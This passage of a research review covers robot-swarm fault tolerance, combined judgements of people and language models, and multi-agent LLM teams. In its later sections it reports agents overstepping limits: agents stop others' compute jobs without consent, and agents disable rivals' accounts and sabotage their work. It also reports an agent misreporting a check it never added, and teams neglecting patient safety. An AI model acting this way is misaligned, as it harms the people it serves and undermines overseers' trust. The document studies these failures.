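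With the antibody method detecting faults, swarms that used early return collected at least 64% more items in 10 of 11 comparisons. Part of this advantage came from timing, because the method detected wear earlier than is best for a swarm that abandons its faulty robots. O'Keeffe therefore also compared early return with shutdown at the best possible moment, and the results were within 20% of each other in nine of the 11 comparisons.

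The stronger argument for early return is that it saves robots, since the swarm that shut them down needed new ones to collect a similar number of items. Early return did much worse in one case, where five robots had to stay in contact to know their positions, but five were too few for that job anyway. The simulated robots wore out within minutes, so a real fleet would make fewer trips for repairs, but it might have to travel much farther.

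### Robots that send false information

A robot that moves normally can still mislead others if its sensor is poor. *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2024) presents a way for such a robot to correct itself. The robots estimate the share of black tiles on a floor. Suppose 90% of the tiles are black, but one robot's sensor is correct only 80% of the time. That robot sees black in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of its readings, and it reports 74% if it assumes that its sensor is perfect.

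If its neighbours estimate 90%, the robot can calculate its own accuracy:

(0.74 + 0.90 − 1)/(2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.80.

A robot can then correct its later estimates, but does so only when a statistical test shows that its estimate differs clearly from its neighbours', because otherwise chance differences could spoil a correct setting. The method greatly reduced the errors from wrong assumptions about accuracy, even when the robots that made them were not a minority. It was limited when every robot started with a wrong assumption, because none could then provide a reliable reference.

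This method relies on neighbours reporting their estimates honestly. A Byzantine fault occurs when a member sends wrong or contradictory information, either through a malfunction or on purpose. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them may be traitors.

One false report can badly distort an average. If 11 robots report 20 boxes at a door and a twelfth reports 500, the average is 60. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is still 20. But the median helps only if most of the reports a robot receives are accurate. If a third of 48 robots send false reports, a robot that receives reports from five chosen at random will get mostly false ones about one time in five.

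In 2023, Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo published a method for neutralising harmful Byzantine robots with a token economy. They recorded the tokens on a blockchain, a shared transaction record that robots keep copies of, so one robot cannot change its own balance alone. In a simple invented version, each robot starts with ten tokens and stakes one on every report. Robots whose reports are close to the median get their tokens back and share the stakes of the others. A robot that always sends wildly false reports runs out of tokens after ten reports and can no longer take part.

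This version would also penalise the first robot to notice a real change, such as a newly blocked aisle, because its report differs from all the others. A designer could delay the payments until more robots have visited the aisle. Maintaining the shared record also takes computing power. Chin and Pinciroli describe the blockchain methods of Strobel and his colleagues as computationally demanding, which is a drawback for small, cheap robots.

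*Swarm Oracle* (2025), a later blockchain design, requires holders of two-thirds of the swarm's reputation tokens to take part in a decision. If tokens are evenly spread, the swarm can therefore tolerate up to a third of its robots being faulty, or 4 out of 12 and 16 out of 48. In short experiments, attacks by one or two robots increased the time to reach agreement by less than 50%. In longer experiments, the swarm gradually cancelled the effects of the attacks.

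A larger swarm is safer under this rule if faults are independent. If each robot has a 10% chance of being faulty, more than a third of the robots are faulty in about four in a thousand swarms of 12, but in only about two in a million swarms of 48. In the model of the swarm moving towards a beacon, by contrast, larger swarms took longer to escape. But faults may not be independent. A faulty software update from maker A could affect ten of the warehouse's 20 robots at once, and adding more robots in the same proportions would still leave half the fleet exposed.

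### Measuring robustness in a simulated warehouse

"Robust" can mean many things, so *Swarm Performance Indicators* (Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert, 2023) proposes formulas for four properties. The formulas compare the percentage change in the swarm's output with the percentage change in another quantity.

- **Robustness** is the change in output plus the share of robots that failed. It is positive if output falls by a smaller percentage than the number of working robots.
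- **Fault tolerance** is the change in output with faulty robots present, minus the change if somebody removes them. It is positive if the faulty robots still help more than they hinder.
- **Scalability** is the change in output divided by the change in the number of robots. A value above 1 means that output grows faster than the swarm.
- **Adaptability** is 1 plus the change in output divided by the size of a change in the task or surroundings. It is positive unless output falls by a larger percentage than the conditions changed.

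The researchers applied these to a simulation in which 25 robots delivered requested items in a fixed order. Without faults, the robots delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. The table shows how many they delivered with one, two or three faulty robots. It also shows the two fault measures for the case with three faulty robots.

| Condition | One | Two | Three | Robustness (three) | Fault tolerance (three) |
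|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots falsely signal that they are in the delivery area | 41 | 38 | 35 | +2% | −3% |
| Robots cannot pick up items | 40 | 41 | 35 | +2% | −3% |
| Robots cannot communicate | 40 | 41 | 40 | +15% | +10% |
| Robots cannot deliver items | 39 | 15 | 12 | −57% | −62% |
| Somebody removes the robots | 39 | 35 | 36 | | |

The false signals did little damage, although other robots used them to find the delivery area. Robots that could not deliver did far more damage, because one of them could pick up the next item in the order and block all later deliveries. When two robots, 8% of the swarm, had this fault, output fell by 62%. The swarm was therefore robust to three of these faults but not the fourth, which is why Milner and colleagues want researchers to name the fault whenever they call a swarm robust.

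Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test of swarm size, 30 robots delivered 33 items, fewer than the 39 that 25 robots delivered in the fault tests. Output in the size test rose from 9 items with five robots to 74 with 100, then fell to 69 with 150, so scalability became negative. Scalability was 1.09 between 30 and 40 robots, but this may only reflect an unusually poor result with 30.

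The adaptability score can also mislead a buyer. When the researchers increased the setting for the warehouse's width from 0.5 to 2 metres, deliveries fell by 83%, from 47 to 8, but the score was still positive, at 0.72, because the width had grown by 300%. When they increased the number of stored items from 60 to 70, deliveries fell by only 30%, from 44 to 31, but the score was −0.77. The formula thus classes the swarm as not adaptable to the extra items but adaptable to the change in width, which reduced deliveries far more.

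## Does pooling the judgements of people and machines make the group wiser?

Pooling judgements relies on the contributors making different mistakes. This applies when a robot takes the median of its own and others' reports, when a company lets several language models vote on an answer, and when a hospital combines a doctor's diagnosis with a program's.

### Why three judges can beat one

Suppose three inspectors in the warehouse check whether a box is damaged, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such inspectors, the majority is right 90% of the time.

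This is a simple case of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If each judge is usually wrong, the majority is right even less often than a single judge. For example, a majority of three inspectors who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

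A plain majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member, even when it is more accurate than the average member. If one inspector is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the company should follow the best inspector if it knows who that is.

### How shared errors limit the gain

Averaging estimates, such as guesses at the number of boxes in a lorry, works in a similar way. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of n errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

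σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding judges reduces only the variance that comes from errors they don't share. If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging ten judgements cuts the variance to 55% of a single judge's, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. No number of judges can cut it below 50%.

| Judges | Variance left, ρ = 0 | Variance left, ρ = 0.2 | Variance left, ρ = 0.5 |
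|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 50.5% |

Voting also helps less when the judgements are correlated. Suppose the three inspectors judge half the boxes from the same photograph and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. They judge the other half independently. Their majority is then right 74.2% of the time, so voting improves their accuracy by only half as much as it would if they judged every box independently.

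### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models in a second collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

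These similarities greatly reduce the value of a large panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On the main set of questions, a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

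A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that one member of the group gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Voting cannot produce the right answer when every member of the group is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them missed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so a buyer who checks models two at a time will underestimate how often they all fail together. The 5.2% figure rests on just 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look like a failure by every model.

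Mixing models from different companies may do little to reduce the errors they share. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 10% and ρ = 0.36, that is 4.2%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 gives 3.3%, while lowering p to 7% and leaving ρ at 0.36 gives 2.8%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured almost exactly this drop in ρ when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading that activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

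Giving copies of one model different instructions does not help much either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this in a mathematics competition. Changing the instructions moved the score by about 2 points, while using a stronger model added 8.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by measuring how differently models write. They compressed two models' answers to unrelated questions together, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed this way. When groups of five models were chosen to differ on this measure, their majority votes gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups. They gave only slightly more right answers, probably because they more often failed to reach a majority. The drop in wrong answers is still useful if a person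 can deal with the unanswered questions.

### Doctors and language models on one panel

Adding people to a group of models can bring more variety than adding another model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The doctors had diagnosed 2,133 written cases on an online platform, and the researchers asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses of each case. Neither group saw the other's answers.

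Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Each model had its own weight, while all doctors shared one. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

Suppose all weights are 1 and the patient has pneumonia. A doctor lists pneumonia first. One model lists a blood clot in the lung and then pneumonia, and another lists bronchitis and then pneumonia. Pneumonia scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, and the other two diagnoses score 1 each. The panel gets the right answer even though two of its three members put something else first, because those two made different mistakes.

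Panels that mixed doctors and models beat single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. Adding one doctor improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five doctors in 55% to 65%.

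The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the best ones gained least from being combined with doctors, so a current model would probably gain less. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. The researchers consider the improvement an upper bound for real clinics. Two of the researchers co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it.

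### When people see the machine's answer before deciding

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a less encouraging result in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that compared people, AI systems and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The table shows the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

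| Comparison | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
| With the person alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, choosing between options | −0.27 |
| With the better of the two, creating text or other content | +0.19 |
| With the better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped the person, but the better of the two working alone would have done better still. The gain for creative work came from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance.

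One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI's advice.

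*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI systems in these experiments were older programs that sort items into categories, so the average may not hold for current language models. But as AI gets stronger, the machine is more often better than the person, which is the unfavourable case.

### Why pooling helped in one case and not the other

Zöller and colleagues combined answers that people and models had given separately, whereas Vaccaro's participants mostly saw the AI's answer first. Seeing that answer can make people repeat the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 online workers judge 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, the workers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. When they first saw up to three possible answers from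 Sonnet, this fell to 20.6%. They did better with these answers when Sonnet was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove that the advice caused the drop.

Advice can still help the person who receives it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it in 35% to 47% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion, though they sometimes switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

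The type of task also matters. In an open-ended diagnosis, wrong answers can be spread over thousands of diseases, while right answers agree. On a yes-or-no question, any two judges who are wrong give the same answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary of the Zöller study by the institution that led it, reports that the advantage applies particularly to complex, open-ended questions.

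If one person and one model each answer yes or no, combining their answers with fixed weights makes the pair only as accurate as the judge with the larger weight. The weights matter only when the two disagree, and then the pair always gives that judge's answer. To do better, the pair needs some sign of which judge is right in each case.

The online workers' results show how hard that is. Groups of three unaided workers were right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of questions, only the workers were right, and on 15.5%, only Sonnet was. Someone who always picked the right side in these disagreements would be right on 78.0% of all questions, and picking it more than 55% of the time would be enough to beat Sonnet. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best selection rule for each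 combination, chosen after seeing the results, the pair averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly better result with GPT-5-mini, with accuracy rising from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Both studies used online workers, and specialists might have caught more errors.

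People can be worth including on a panel even when they are no more accurate than a second model, because their errors may be less correlated with the first model's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between workers' and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. But a large gap in skill can cancel this advantage. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared predictions of new ventures' success and found that combining the best human forecaster with the best model did not improve on the model alone.

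People may also learn when to trust a machine if they find out afterwards who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined Vaccaro's 74 papers and found that only ten included experiments that told participants the right answers afterwards. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone if the people got this feedback, and 0.31 worse if they didn't. The first figure could be due to chance, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. A warehouse could provide such feedback with little effort by telling operators each evening which of the day's fault alarms were real.

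### People who deliberate as a "swarm"

The doctors on Zöller's panels never talked to one another. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, call this kind of pooling the wisdom of crowds, and reserve "collective intelligence" for groups whose members interact. Discussion can spread a good argument that averaging would hide, but it can also spread one member's mistake, as when robots copy a neighbour's opinion.

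Unanimous AI, an American company, has built two systems for live group decisions. In the first, Swarm, participants pull towards different answers at the same time. The Stanford Daily's *Artificial swarm intelligence diagnoses pneumonia better than individual computer or doctor* (2018) describes this as a "tug-of-war". Despite the name, a central program processes everyone's input.

*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* describes a test in which thirteen radiologists, split into two groups, judged 50 chest X-rays alone and then again as a swarm. The swarms made 33% fewer errors than the doctors did alone, according to the Stanford Daily. But an ordinary vote among six or seven doctors should also beat one doctor, and the doctors in the swarms were seeing each X-ray for the second time. Stanford Health Care lists Louis Rosenberg and Gregg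 Willcox, who both work for Unanimous AI, among the paper's authors.

The second system, Thinkscape, divides a crowd into small chat groups. A language-model agent in each group passes the group's strongest points to other groups. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024) describes a session with 241 people in 47 groups of five or six. Small groups let everyone speak and might help a minority view last longer, as a short communication range did among the robots that had to notice a better site.

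The evidence that this makes groups more accurate comes mainly from the company:

- In the session with 241 people, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, asked how many gumballs were in a jar. The swarm's estimate was closer than GPT-4's, which was off by 42%. This was one question about one jar.
- *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) reports an IQ score of 100 for the average participant, 115 for the pooled answers of 35 people and 128 for swarms. Pooling separate answers therefore produced more than half of the 28-point gain without any discussion.
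- In *Conversational Forecasting using Hyperchat AI* (2026), groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans predicted the results of 50 games after allowing for the bookmakers' handicap, and were right 62% of the time. Somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

Researchers outside the company have also used Swarm. *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (2022), by Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues, all at the University of California, San Francisco, studied knee scans. The study was not fully independent, since the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging's *Using a digital Swarm® platform to improve consensus among radiologists* describes a research collaboration with Unanimous AI. It also aimed to improve agreement among radiologists, who can agree on a wrong diagnosis. A team with no link to the company could test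 the method more directly by giving some groups a swarm session and others the same time to answer alone, then comparing the swarms' answers with a simple vote or average.

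## Do these methods work for teams of language-model agents?

Language-model agents have some advantages over robots as team members. They can explain their plans in ordinary language, read one another's files and pass on a long report in seconds. But each agent acts only on its context, the text that contains its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its own work. When one agent changes a file, the others have no information about the change until it appears in their contexts. Each agent therefore has a partial view of the job, like a robot that senses only a few metres of aisle.

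*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to organise a team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers together. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the job, hands out the parts and checks the results. In a decentralised team, every agent can talk to every other, and they discuss the job until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk to one another.

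### When more agents help

The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared these four structures with a single agent. They used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total computation, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the change in average success rate relative to a single agent on four of the six sets.

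| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Hybrid teams did 73.1% better than a single agent on financial analysis and 39.1% worse on planning. On the fifth set of tasks, which involved repairing software, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

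Financial questions are easy to split up, because one agent can search company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the stock and a third craft the wall, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

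How much time extra agents save depends on how much of the job the team can divide. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes, a team can divide 50 of those minutes equally, and each extra agent adds 2 minutes of messages and checking. Five agents then finish in 10 + 50/5 + 4 × 2 = 28 minutes, and ten agents in 33. If the team can divide only 10 of the 60 minutes, two agents finish in 57 minutes, five take the full 60, and ten take 69.

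Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to worsen performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of how easily a task divides, because the financial questions were both easy to divide and difficult for a single agent, while the planning tasks were neither. If the 45% limit held generally, a better model that passed it on financial questions would gain nothing from extra agents, even though the questions would be as easy to divide as before. The researchers' statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in success, but it picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It is therefore more useful for choosing a structure than for predicting how well that structure will perform.

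The study's figures for how much teams multiplied errors, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, measure the extra computation that errors caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

### Kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 1,600 records of teams at work, from seven programs for building such teams. With the help of six expert annotators, they identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

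- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its assigned role or does not recognise that the job is finished.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent withholds information or ignores what a colleague has told it.
- **Verification:** for example, the team stops without checking the result properly.

The teams used models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the frequencies are out of date. Only the second category clearly consists of coordination failures, because a single agent can also ignore instructions or check its work badly.

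A team's structure influences which failures it is prone to. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams estimated the probability of an event. In the first, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the group persuaded a correct minority to abandon its view. In the second, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, agents had to reach a consensus and settled near the midpoint. With only one case of each, these examples illustrate the risks but don't show how common they are.

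*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes agents that "fail incompetently", by doing unreliable work, from agents that "fail competently", by pursuing their own goals well in ways that harm the group. Better models should reduce the first kind of failure but could make the second worse.

### Two coding agents and one program

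*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can change the same program at once. Each of the 652 tasks consists of two new features that are compatible but affect overlapping parts of the code. Each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the program. The agents can send messages at any time but cannot see each other's code. Software then merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

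Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is likely when every agent has to succeed. If each agent independently did its part correctly 83% of the time, the rates would be 69%, 57% and 47%. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the extra agents also interfered with one another's work.

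Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise success. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for pairs that did not. But agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still fail because they had never discussed what the code should do.

The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent reported adding a check that was missing from the merged program. The remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Unlike Tambe's simulated helicopters, which often failed because a message never came, these agents often failed to use messages they had received.

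*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 of the tasks. A single agent completed 26 and a pair completed 13, still half as many. Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the original 652 tasks to be broken. Broken tasks would lower the success rates of both pairs and single agents, so they probably do not explain the gap.

Their own system, Relic, is designed to make promises binding. When agents keep running into the same problem, they can propose a rule, such as one requiring a second agent to review any change that others depend on. If the team approves the rule, software enforces it. A pair using Relic completed 28 of the 47 tasks, two more than the single agent, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a larger test, new agents received rules from earlier work that they had no memory of. Their programs scored 25.4% for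 correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

### Do better models coordinate better?

A better model does not make up for missing information. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents could adapt to a change made elsewhere in the same project. Without notice of the change, a leading model, a small model and a model from a second company all failed every time. With a plan that included the information, the leading models always adapted and the small one adapted 60% of the time.

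When agents can communicate, stronger models' performance usually drops less when they work together. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared 11 models working alone and in teams. The weakest succeeded about half as often in teams as they did alone, and even the strongest did worse. The drop was largest on tasks that required agents to coordinate in space, which is a bad sign for teams that have to direct robots.

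*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) is more encouraging. Its agents played cooperative games with unfamiliar partners and achieved the best scores yet in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In the card game Hanabi, specially trained programs were still better overall. Only the most capable models did this well. The games also had fixed rules that both partners knew, whereas agents writing software together may have to discover that the features they are building depend on each other.

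Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes larger teams, in which 10 to 80 agents were told to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Each group of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed around 900 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on the newer Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that teams would come to rely on training instead of elaborate instructions, but Anthropic does not say what made Sonnet 5 different.

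The researchers also tried assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive, and neither made much difference. But all the games were bad, so the experiment could not show whether one structure would have produced a better game.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The shared facts carried too much weight because several agents repeated them. The same problem occurs in a swarm when a robot with a fresh reading hears only from neighbours that have copied an old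 one.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in most of these experiments had a common goal. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied agents that serve different people who share something, such as a budget or a calendar. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving everybody, with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others.

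In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never did anything. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, on average about four to seven times per run. The owners of those jobs might object, even though runs in which this happened usually scored higher, perhaps because an agent had decided which jobs mattered most.

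An extra agent that directed the others improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the researchers told this lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people beat the coordinator, but teams serving sixteen did not. In a second setting, where four people wanted their code changes included before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they all knew the order of priority. The teams mainly needed a priority rule like the one the Dallas drone companies use, and a lead was only one way to supply it.

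A lead agent did not help when agents acted before reading their messages. In a third setting, personal assistants placed a joint order, and one person had made a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The request had been sent to the ordering agent in 94% to 99% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5. Letting only a lead place the order saved 47.4% of the requests, about the same as a plain rerun (45.5%). Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages saved 73.1%.

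Anthropic's researchers gave three agents conflicting goals. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none was told about the others. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote software that kept shutting down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Fixing code was enough to stop the Wikipedia bots that kept reversing each other, because their goals didn't conflict. The three agents' goals did, so a person with authority over the program has to choose the language.

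### When safety is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why a team may behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

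The agents had two goals that they could not both meet: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even if it treated only those 27, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

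With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 with two less capable models. In a second experiment, the agents wrote a news recommendation program with the safety goal of avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that experiment, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A company therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or even tests of the same team on another task, to predict how safely a team will behave.

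The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents did, and they less often discovered that it was missing patients or tried to fix the problem. On average across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs did. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

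That calculation cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap. A language model also labelled the behaviours after being given each program's results, which may have biased the labels. There is stronger evidence that responsibility matters, because the gap usually shrank when the manager made one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead together with a written safety specification from the manager. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

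These behaviours explain the gap less well for the news program, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. The combined remedy still helped, but with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested agents writing consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. With Opus 4.1, appointing an ethics lead made the team's proposals more ethical than a single agent's. All the models in the study were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

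### What carries over from swarms

The threshold model of ant colonies may explain why naming one agent can work better than instructing all of them. Copies of one language model probably have nearly the same threshold for acting, so they may all wait or all act at once. Naming one of them safety lead gives that agent a lower threshold for that job.

Agents' tendency to act alike causes other problems. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they flooded it with requests. In one run, it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

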